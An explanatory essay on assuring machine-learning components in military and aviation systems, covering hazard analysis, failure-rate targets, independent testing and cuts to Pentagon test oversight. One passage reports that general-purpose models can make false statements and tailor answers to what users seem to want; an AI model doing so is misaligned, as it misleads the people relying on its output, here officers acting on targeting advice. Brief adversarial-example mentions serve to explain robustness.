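# Deploying machine learning in military and safety-critical systems: assurance, program management and the case for dedicated research

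## What assurance of a learned system involves

Machine learning makes software from examples. An algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and no engineer writes the rules that connect input to output. A learned component is the part of a larger system that gets its behavior from this training. Carmakers, hospitals, aircraft manufacturers and armed forces now put learned components into safety-critical systems, which are engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Assurance is the work of building confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Most of that evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that the builders met the specification, and validation checks that the specification described the right system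 for the job.

Assuring a learned system raises three questions. The first is practical: what engineers, buyers and testers should do, from the decision to use a learned component through to its upkeep in service. The second is how managers will find the staff, time and independent judgment to do that work. The third is whether present methods are good enough, or whether reliable deployment depends on research that someone must pay for.

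A camera under an aircraft might feed a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle and labels it, for example as a "truck" or "armored vehicle". Helicopter pilots might use it to check a landing site, and a drone's remote crew might use it to find targets. Two of its possible failures are especially serious. It can miss a truck parked on the landing site, or it can label a farmer's truck as a military one. Such software is typical of the field. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that American military AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

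### Hazards, requirements and tests

Safety engineers start from what could go wrong. The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method for American weapons and vehicles. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. Hazard analysis systematically lists the hazards and assigns each a severity and a probability.

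A matrix combines severity and probability ratings into a risk level. Landing a helicopter on an undetected truck could kill people, so its severity is "catastrophic". If the team judges the event "remote", meaning unlikely but possible within the life of one aircraft, the risk is Serious. If the team can show that it is "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million, the risk falls to Medium. The team then looks for ways to lower the risk, in this order of preference: designing the hazard out, reducing it by changing the design, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and using signs, procedures and training. For the most severe hazards, the Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone. This advice applies directly to learned components, because having the crew check the picture is a procedure.

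No design eliminates all risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which society sets and which varies by context. For example, the tolerable risk for the same airplane differs between airline and military service.

The hazard analysis leads to written requirements. For example, an alarm must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A designer turns that requirement into a design, a programmer implements it in a few lines of code, and a tester tries 490 feet and 510 feet, with the gear up and down. Every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement has a test, so a reviewer can check the links in either direction. Engineers draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left, coding at the bottom, and tests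 rising on the right, opposite the requirements they check. DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, depends on this tracing.

The assurance argument holds only within the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as place, weather, targets, sensors and users. The record within those limits is very good. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

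### Where learning breaks the chain

A program can set a written top-level requirement for a detector, for example that it must find a given share of vehicles in daylight from a given height, but nobody can write down what a truck looks like in pixels. Below that level, the specification of a learned component is, as the National Academies put it, a set of training examples, in this case photographs on which people have drawn boxes. A missing season or a badly drawn box is therefore a fault in the specification. The set is also always incomplete, since no one can photograph every combination of vehicle, light, angle and ground. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that an input lying between two training examples will get an answer lying between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy this smoothness assumption poorly.

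*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can take from aviation certification, quotes European certification work that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that testers cannot rely on repeating a test, because the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of language models that pick their words partly at random, but it is much less of a problem for the vehicle detector, since a frozen network will normally return the same boxes for the same image. The detector is hard to test because testers can infer little from one result about the next. The altitude alarm contains a single comparison with 500 feet, so a pass at 490 is good evidence for every height below it, whereas a correct box on one photograph of a truck is weak evidence about a photograph of the same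 truck half in shadow.

Training also normally leaves some errors. The algorithm minimizes the average error over the examples but rarely gets it to zero, and even zero error would not guarantee correct results on new images. The National Academies report a best accuracy of 97 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, while some critical functions must fail no more than about once in a billion. Errors are unevenly distributed, because minimizing an average favors common cases at the expense of rare ones. A system can also learn to rely on incidental features of its training data. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. A detector trained mostly on photographs of vehicles on roads may similarly depend on the road.

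Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies describe a race in which a drone flown by a learned model beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat the model easily. For the detector, the shift might be dust, a new camera, or a region where people drive different trucks. Laboratory results can also overstate performance in use because aircraft carry limited computing hardware. By Steckler's account, the best object detectors that run on such small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

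Reviewers who distrust the tests of ordinary software can read its code, but a large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and the National Academies consider it impossible to find gaps in coverage by inspecting them. Testers of ordinary code also judge their tests by how many of the code's branches they have exercised. This measure is of little use for a network, because a network puts every image through nearly the same arithmetic, so a single photograph exercises almost all of it.

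Retraining also complicates assurance. When a programmer corrects the altitude alarm, the team can trace which other functions depend on it and retest those. The detector uses one set of numbers for all vehicle types, so training it to find a new type can alter its output on every old one. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" from research on self-driving cars, in which training on crash data produced evasive maneuvers so violent that they caused more crashes. The team still has to retrain the detector because vehicles keep appearing that were not in its training data, and each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

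Engineers can compensate for some of this elsewhere in the system, for example by adding radar or a runtime monitor. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe fallback when a condition is violated. But a monitor that must recognize fog or an unfamiliar vehicle is often a learned component itself and makes its own errors. Its validity depends on whether its training data varied in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

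### The people, and a gap between professions

A program manager answers for the detector's cost, schedule and performance. The developer, usually a contractor, gathers the data and trains the model. In developmental tests, testers look for faults and check specifications while the design can still change. In operational tests, they give the system to real users in realistic conditions and judge whether it does its job. A safety reviewer, or in civil aviation a certifier, decides whether the evidence supports the claim of safety. The developer may set out that claim in an assurance case, which is a structured written argument. The operators are the aircrew who act on the detector's boxes. Above them all, a decision authority approves the program's next stage or its fielding and accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense requires that acceptance before anyone exposes people to a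 known hazard. For Serious and High risks, a user representative at the same level as the official who accepts the risk must formally concur.

Independent testing matters more for learned systems than for ordinary software. If the developer and the tester use the same summer photographs, the tests won't show how a detector performs in other seasons. The National Academies therefore want the testing team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data.

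Several of these people come from professions that have had little to do with each other, which the National Academies call the most important finding of their study. Machine-learning researchers mostly work on a component in isolation, try to raise its average score on a shared benchmark, and value methods that work in many environments. Safety engineers start with one system in one operating domain, list the ways it can fail, and expect to be able to trace how its parts work. The two groups also use terms differently. For example, machine-learning developers use "validation set" to mean data for tuning a model during development, which a safety engineer would not call validation. The committee criticized machine-learning researchers for seeming ready to enter dangerous fields without examining the risks. It also found that many safety standards do not address learning directly, and that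 a few forbid some uses of it. These are an expert committee's judgments as of the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also makes grants for AI safety, paid for the study, which matters because the committee calls for more research.

Later work in aviation supports the diagnosis but also suggests that the gap can narrow. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a recurring mismatch between machine learning, where developers iterate between data and model, and certification, where a project passes documented gates in order. In 2020 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and the company Daedalean tried to reconcile the two by redrawing the V as a W, which adds separate planning and checks for data and training. Aviation grades software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. For a few uses, such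 as reading runway signs, developers have shown that learned components can fit the conventional process up to level C, which excludes the functions whose failure is most likely to kill.

### Narrow and general-purpose models

The vehicle detector is a narrow model, and if the developer freezes it at delivery, the parameters used in flight are the same ones the testers examined. A general-purpose model is a large model, usually bought from a commercial laboratory, that can do many tasks and is updated often. Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, has relied mostly on narrow computer-vision models since 2017 and recently gained general-purpose ones. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets processed in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a model from the company Anthropic,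 raised it to 5,000. Those figures measure speed, not how many of the targets were correct. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Each of these problems is worse for general-purpose models. A team can at least try to list the conditions in which a vehicle detector will work, but there is no obvious boundary to those conditions for a model trained on much of the internet. The National Academies also noted that such models can produce false statements or adjust their answers to what a user seems to want, and judged that they fell short of safety standards. The committee did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots. A targeting assistant is hard to classify as purely digital or not, because its output is text on a screen but an error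 in that text can kill someone if an officer acts on it.

### What changes in military use

Like civil systems, military systems must withstand weather, wear and careless users, but they also face an enemy who studies them. Russian and Ukrainian troops set out inflatable and plywood decoys, lay smoke and wear cloaks that mask their heat. Steckler recalls that US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Researchers have also altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that no person would notice, and a well-known network then labeled it an ostrich. An error rate from a test set is a fair forecast only if the system meets a similar mix of images in the field, but an enemy picks the images that the model handles worst.

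Data is also scarcer for military systems. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. No comparable record exists for drones over unfamiliar battlefields. The manager of an Army program to supply trusted AI said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabeled. Much military data is also secret, so many of the people best able to find faults in it are not allowed to see it.

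People can die when a system arrives late, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not written into law. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in the magazine War on the Rocks, think many of these barriers should have been removed sooner but doubt that the Pentagon has built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. Steckler wants testing modernized and warns that cutting it drastically could slow adoption, because troops will make little use of systems they do not trust.

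Civil and military practice also differ in who gives approval. An airliner's manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that neither sells nor flies the aircraft. For a military drone, the service that wants it, the office that buys it and the official who accepts its risk usually belong to the same department, and that official may be under orders to field it quickly.

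## Deciding whether to use a learned component and how reliable it must be

Before anyone writes a requirement for the vehicle detector, the program manager has to decide whether the job needs a learned component and, if so, how often that component may fail. Both decisions depend on the consequences of its errors, which depend more on what the component is used for than on the model.

### Uses in order of consequence

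Errors by an office assistant are the least serious. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, plans in its AI strategy to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models through a service named GenAI.mil. A wrong sentence in a draft memo wastes someone's time. Errors in tools for analysts, such as Maven's image search, are more serious because an analyst may miss a vehicle or be sent to check what turns out to be a barn. Bad advice on targets is more serious still because an officer may fire because of it. Under the strategy, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Errors are most serious when the component steers a vehicle or releases a weapon and nobody can correct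 it in time. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The uses the auditors examined included agents and automatic target recognition.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, rates software by how much control it has. A conference briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, lists the five categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. Autonomous software can cause a mishap before anyone can intervene, whereas influential software supplies information that a person weighs. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) explain in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* that software with more control needs more assurance work.

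One model can fall into several categories, depending on how it is used. The vehicle detector is influential when a helicopter crew uses it to check a landing site they can also see, and close to autonomous when its bounding boxes guide a munition that has lost its radio link. Even the office assistant becomes safety-critical if a mechanic asks it how tightly to fasten a rotor bolt. The team therefore has to classify each use separately and revisit the classification when users find new ones.

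### Severity and tolerable failure rates

Once the team knows how the component will be used, it does a hazard analysis to rate the severity of each possible failure. The severity determines how often that failure can be tolerated. For airliners, the scale comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety.

| Class | Effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
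|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

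The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people. Dividing the goal among them limits each to one occurrence in a billion hours. This limit applies to the failure condition as a whole, which occurs only if the backups also fail, and not to any single part.

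The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. A network that alone decided whether a runway was clear for landing would break this rule no matter how accurate it was. The agency treats a calculation that meets the numerical target as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough.

A civil aircraft manufacturer that misses a numerical safety target generally has to change the design, but a military program can instead ask a more senior official to accept the risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) counts a single death, or damage of $10 million, as catastrophic. At that severity, the program manager may accept a Medium risk, meaning a probability below one in a million per flight hour or sortie. A Serious risk, from one in a million up to one in 100,000, goes to the program executive officer,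 who oversees several programs. Anything higher needs the signature of the service's acquisition executive.

Neither scheme was built for software that makes errors at a steady rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidelines deliberately give conventional software no failure probability and instead require a more rigorous development process where failure would be more severe. The Pentagon's software safety handbook, quoted in the NDIA briefing, tells analysts to assume that software will fail with a probability of one unless analysis supports a lower figure. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical target for learned components. MIL-STD-882E is further behind. In 2023, a speaker at another NDIA conference noted that it contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision.

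### When something simpler is better

If an engineer can write the rule, as with the altitude alarm, there is little reason to train a network to approximate it. According to the National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a key reason for using machine learning in safety-critical systems is flexibility in "open worlds", meaning places that nobody has fully mapped or modeled. An airport is closer to a closed world, so a team that wants to warn pilots away from a one-way taxiway could try comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map before considering a network that reads signs. The map may be out of date and an enemy may jam the satellite signal, but testers already know how to look for those faults.

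Sometimes the better choice is no automation. On a clear day, a crew that can see the whole landing site gains little from a detector that draws boxes on a screen, and has one more thing to watch. At night in dust, the detector may be useful enough to justify its errors. The case for leaving a job to people is strongest when they have time to do it well and a machine's error would be hard to undo. A manager can also give the component a smaller job. A detector too unreliable to choose a landing site may still be good enough to show the crew which areas to check again.

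### 97 percent and one in a billion

The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot by themselves meet a failure target of one in a billion, since 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet falls far short of it. Safety engineers therefore have to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not.

The two figures are in different units, since ImageNet accuracy is based on errors per image and the aviation target on failures per hour of flight. Some errors are also harmless, such as confusing two of the many dog breeds among ImageNet's labels. The 97.0 percent figure, from a 2019 paper, is probably the more generous of the two usual scores, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

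Even so, the conclusion holds, because a component with a 3 percent error rate that makes one safety-relevant decision an hour will make an error about every 33 hours. To keep to one error in a billion hours, it could make that decision only once every 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. If only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the interval would still be more than three years of continuous flight, and a real camera system makes several decisions a second. Newer networks score better than the 2019 one, but cutting the error rate to a quarter makes little difference when it is about 30 million times too high even at one decision an hour.

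### From a hazard limit to a component target

The comparison leaves out the rest of the system. Engineers can account for it by multiplying three probabilities, because the accident happens only if the crew needs the function, the component fails, and the other safeguards also fail.

hazard rate per hour = demands per hour × component failures per demand × chance that the other safeguards also fail

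Suppose the hazard analysis allows 10⁻⁷ landings on an unseen vehicle per flight hour. A vehicle is standing on the chosen site once in 100 flight hours (10⁻² per hour), and the crew and other sensors fail to notice 1 in 10 of the vehicles that the detector misses (10⁻¹). The detector may then fail with a probability of 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻² × 10⁻¹) = 10⁻⁴ per demand, or one vehicle in 10,000, which is demanding but far less strict than one in a billion.

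The target is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the squadron moves to a crowded district where a vehicle is on the site once every 10 hours, the target tightens to 10⁻⁵, even though the software has not changed. The safeguards' failure probability is easier to get wrong because it must be the chance that they fail when the detector has already failed. This equals their ordinary failure rate only if the failures are independent. Dust that hides a truck from the camera also hides it from the crew, so both can fail together. If the safeguards always fail when the detector does, they provide no protection, and the target is again 10⁻⁵.

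When the safeguard is a person, the 1 in 10 figure may be little better than a guess. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors. Its analysts instead ask whether the crew will recognize the warning and can act on it without too much work. If so, they assume the crew will succeed.

### The emergency-braking case

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, extends the calculation from failures per use to errors per image. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera looks ahead while the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches the images for No Entry signs, and an alert warns the crew if they are approaching a prohibited area. The system can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai's figures cover only the alert. Because the pilots are already watching for signs, an earlier safety assessment rated a lost or faulty alert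 as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The analysts divided that limit among the parts that could fail, allowed for the usual number of signs and length of flight, and gave the learned component a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which means it may miss a sign in one taxi operation out of 5,000.

The network gets more than one look. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 meters while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. If the network has to pick up the sign from 85 meters away, that leaves a little over a second, during which it examines 12 images. Ordinary software then confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6 of them, so the component fails only when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

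chance of failure = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of (12 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough, and present methods can easily achieve this. The designer chooses the threshold, and requiring only 5 detections raises the allowed miss rate to about 0.18, while requiring 7 lowers it to about 0.09. A lower threshold should also cause more false alarms, but Pai has not yet included these and says that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

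The allowed miss rate depends heavily on the assumption that misses in different images are independent. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in all of them. In the extreme case where the network sees the sign in every image or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means missing the sign in one taxi operation out of ten, 500 times the limit. Assuming independence also makes the strictest target in aviation, one in a billion, look implausibly easy to meet. The same formula would then allow a miss rate of about 2 percent per image, which a network not much better than the 97 percent one would satisfy.

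Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirement and that testers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. This is reasonable as long as testers check the limit for the whole taxi operation and not just the limit for single images. The 0.1 figure gives developers a target, but a network could meet it and still be unsafe.

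### "At least as good as a human"

A simpler standard would be to field a component once it does the job at least as well as a person. People make mistakes, society tolerates many of them, and it seems perverse to reject a machine that would make fewer. The standard works best where the machine takes over a whole job under the same conditions as a person and someone has counted the human failures, which is why Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers.

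Most military and aviation uses lack such a count. If the FAA cannot put a probability on crew error, a manufacturer cannot show that its component errs less often than a crew. Similarly, an air force that has never measured how often its analysts mislabel trucks cannot show that a detector does better. It would also have to decide whether to compare the detector with an average analyst, a rested expert, or an analyst using the best conventional tools. The last is usually the fair comparison, because that is what the air force would use if it rejected the detector.

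A person and a model with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. The racing drone's record on its original track was a poor guide to its skill on a changed one. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same blind spot, so an enemy who finds it can use it against the whole fleet. Speed also affects the risk, because if software lets a force process five times as many targets at the same error rate, the number of wrong targets rises fivefold.

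The standard can also be too strict. Suppose a pilot misses one sign in 1,000 and the network misses one in 100. Replacing the pilot with the network would lead to ten times as many missed signs. But if the network is used to alert the pilot, and their errors are independent, the two together miss only one sign in 100,000, which makes taxiing much safer. This benefit disappears if the pilot comes to rely on the alerts and stops looking. Once the pilot misses more than one sign in ten, the pair miss more signs than the pilot originally did alone.

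### The cost of delay

The longer a system is analyzed, the longer people do without it. The Department of War's strategy makes a strong version of this argument. It directs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks".

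The National Academies point out that a limit on tolerable risk can be set too low as well as too high, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline would accept today. A Ukrainian unit that loses most of its drones to jamming has good reason to try an imperfect navigation system now, particularly if the most likely failure is that a drone misses its target, as it would have without the system.

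But the strategy states its judgment as a general rule and gives no estimate for either side. A 30-day deadline is easy to defend for an office assistant, but for advice on targets it means replacing the model about as fast as anyone can gather evidence about it. The argument also depends on testing, because nobody can say that a detector will prevent more deaths than it causes without some idea of how often it fails. And the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain from speed. A farmer whose truck the detector mislabels doesn't benefit from troops getting it sooner.

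A commander who cannot wait can still limit the risk by limiting how much the system is used. The U.S. Air Force requires programs to estimate expected future losses for Serious and High risks, and gives the example of a fault that destroys an aircraft with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In a trial of 100 flight hours, the chance of losing an aircraft to that fault is about one in 1,000. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one aircraft in that time. An official might sensibly accept the first risk and refuse the second. However, 100 hours without a crash would be far too few to show that the rate was 10⁻⁵.

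## Organizing the program: authority, staff, schedule and independent testers

A failure target for the vehicle detector is useful only if somebody can check it. That requires a tester who does not answer to the contractor, several months in the schedule, money not already spent on training the network, and an official who can refuse to field the detector. The program manager has to arrange all of this at the start of the program.

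### An owner for the remaining risk

When a learned component fails, everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. If an object detector misses a truck and a helicopter lands on it, the fault could be with the people who labeled the training photographs, the engineers who trained the network, the testers whose images included no such truck, or the crew who trusted the screen. American weapons programs deal with this by having one named official accept the remaining risk. Most of the benefit comes before any accident, because an official who has to sign has a reason to ask for the evidence.

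The official's job also continues after signing, because each retraining changes the risk that the official accepted. Military officers move to new posts every few years, so the program has to name a successor and explain to that person why the first official thought the risk acceptable.

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy also calls for "single accountable leaders", but mainly to make them answer for speed. One leader runs each of seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which include GenAI.mil and the agents for campaign planning, and shows progress to the deputy secretary every month. The monthly reports focus on how fast a project deploys software and how long each cycle takes. The strategy also asks for measures of "mission impact", which could include errors, but doesn't define them. If a project's leader also accepts the safety risk, an extra month of testing will count against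 the project in the next report, and no report will show an accident that the testing may have prevented. It is safer to have the risk accepted by someone who is not judged on the project's schedule.

### Testers from the start

Suppose a detector program lasts 24 months and the testers join in month 20, in April. They ask for images of vehicles in snow, and the contractor has none. The program can either wait until December or field a detector that nobody has tried in winter. If the testers had joined in the first month, the same request would have added one line to the data plan.

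GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares Pentagon test policy with the practices of leading companies. These companies bring testers in early, test in short repeated cycles, give testers the developer's digital models of the product, and seek user feedback throughout. GAO found some of this in Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases, but little in the policies for major programs or for the "middle tier", a fast track that skips many of the usual acquisition steps. Major programs and the middle tier account for most spending on new weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

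Independent testing matters because a developer who has worked on the detector for a year knows which images it handles badly and may, without any dishonesty, come to think of them as unfair. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's paper on how program managers buy AI, the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Complying can be slow because, as Courtney notes, the services label their data by different conventions, so one service's testers may have to rework their images before they can score another's model. If one service labels a pickup with a mounted gun a "truck" and the other labels it an "armored vehicle", some of the detector's apparent errors will only be differences in labeling.

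Involving testers early can weaken their independence, because testers who helped shape a design may be reluctant to fail it. A program can reduce this danger by having the testers help write the requirements and the test plan while keeping the test images from the developer. It can also assign the operational test to a second team that took no part in the design.

### Time, money and gates

Testing comes late in most schedules, so earlier delays cut into the time available for it. If a program sets aside six months for tests and the contractor delivers the network four months late, the testers have only two months left unless the fielding date moves. The manager can preserve the full test period by postponing fielding whenever delivery is late, and can keep the testing money in a budget line that the development team can't spend.

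The plan should also assume that the detector will fail its first serious test. Gathering new photographs, labeling them, retraining the network and testing it again can easily take as long as the first round. If the schedule leaves no time for this, the decision authority must either cancel the program or field a detector with a known fault.

GAO found that weapons programs regularly begin with unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will do in its tests. When the tests reveal faults, costs rise and dates slip, and the program then cites testing as a cause of the delay. GAO's auditors, who call testing the "canary in the coal mine", think it reveals the underlying problems and does not cause them.

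A stage gate is a point at which the decision authority releases or withholds money for the next stage. The authority should base that decision on evidence, not just the date. For the detector, the first gate might require photographs from every season and region in the operating domain. The second might require a frozen version to meet its target on images that the contractor has never seen, and the third might require crews to choose safer landing sites with the detector than without it. Each check costs more than the one before, so rejecting a bad detector at the first gate wastes much less money than rejecting it at the third.

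Too many gates can delay a program until its product is useless. The 79 major weapons programs that GAO reviewed in 2025 expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for the 82 it reviewed in 2019. A vehicle detector designed 12 years ago would be of little use now. GAO therefore favors short cycles, each ending in a simple version that troops can use and criticize. Evidence gates can fit this approach if each version has to pass only the checks needed for its own use.

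### Shared tools and specialist staff

Few programs can afford to build everything a tester needs, but several could share a range with real trucks, decoys and jammers and fly their cameras over it. They could also share scoring software and labeled images, which would let a manager compare two contractors' detectors on the same pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes a similar case for common tasks and measures across the Pentagon. Contractors may train their models to do well on any test they know in advance, so whoever runs the range has to keep some of its images secret and replace them regularly.

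The Pentagon gave much of this work to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In 2022 the department set out 64 lines of effort to build tools, processes and staff for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy enough that troops will adopt it. According to the GAO review of October 2026, the CDAO writes guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out with their own people and money. One of the first efforts the department completed was to have each service and agency name a lead for Responsible AI.

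Progress since then has been slow. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of GAO's review, reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four services and agencies told the auditors they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets. The Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, a figure that Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports. The ten posts include an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

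The office was not designed to examine every AI use, since the services are responsible for their own systems. Its three people could not examine the 378 uses that the Pentagon had reported by then, a total that officials thought was probably too low. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports on a GAO survey that is a better guide to practice. Ten services and agencies each answered questions about one AI use. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to. Yet four said they had not identified operational risks for the use in question, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs once it was in service. Ten hand-picked cases, surveyed in the summer of 2025, cannot give a rate for the whole department, but they show that a service can have an oversight committee without having done a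 basic risk analysis.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address its staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which remained open. In December 2023, GAO had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Agencies that lack AI experts depend on contractors to explain their own products, and officials at civilian agencies told auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that they struggled to find data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

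The January strategy and a later presidential memorandum both tell officials to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff. Those powers help only if somebody assigns the recruits to testing. An office that must report monthly on how fast it deploys systems will be tempted to put them all on development.

### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that worked badly in the hands of troops. The services run their own operational tests, but the director's office approves the test plans for major programs, judges whether the tests were adequate, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The office is valuable because it is independent of the services that want the weapons.

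In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. His reasons were that such work slowed the delivery of good weapons and that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

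The figure of 30 is now out of date. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the reorganization, shows that the number of authorized civilian posts had partly recovered by January 2026.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
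| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126, and the table does not explain the difference. The office now has about half of its former posts if the earlier total was 89, and a little over a third if it was 126. Cyber assessment has recovered almost to its old size, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. The table has no separate line for AI.

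The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon had canceled or merged some of the dropped programs, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Dividing the number of programs by the posts in the table gives about three per post before the staff cuts, nearly six just after them, and just under four in January 2026. This measure is crude because it leaves out military staff and counts a fighter aircraft and a radio as equal work. It suggests that each person's workload has risen by less than the staff cuts imply, partly because the office oversees about a third fewer programs.

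Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. The order also ended a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stored the office's test data, and staff lost easy access to the data for about two months. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. Its evidence of increased risk comes largely from interviews with people whose office had shrunk, and it did not identify a weapon that had failed as a result. But such failures would take time to appear, and a smaller test office is less likely to find them.

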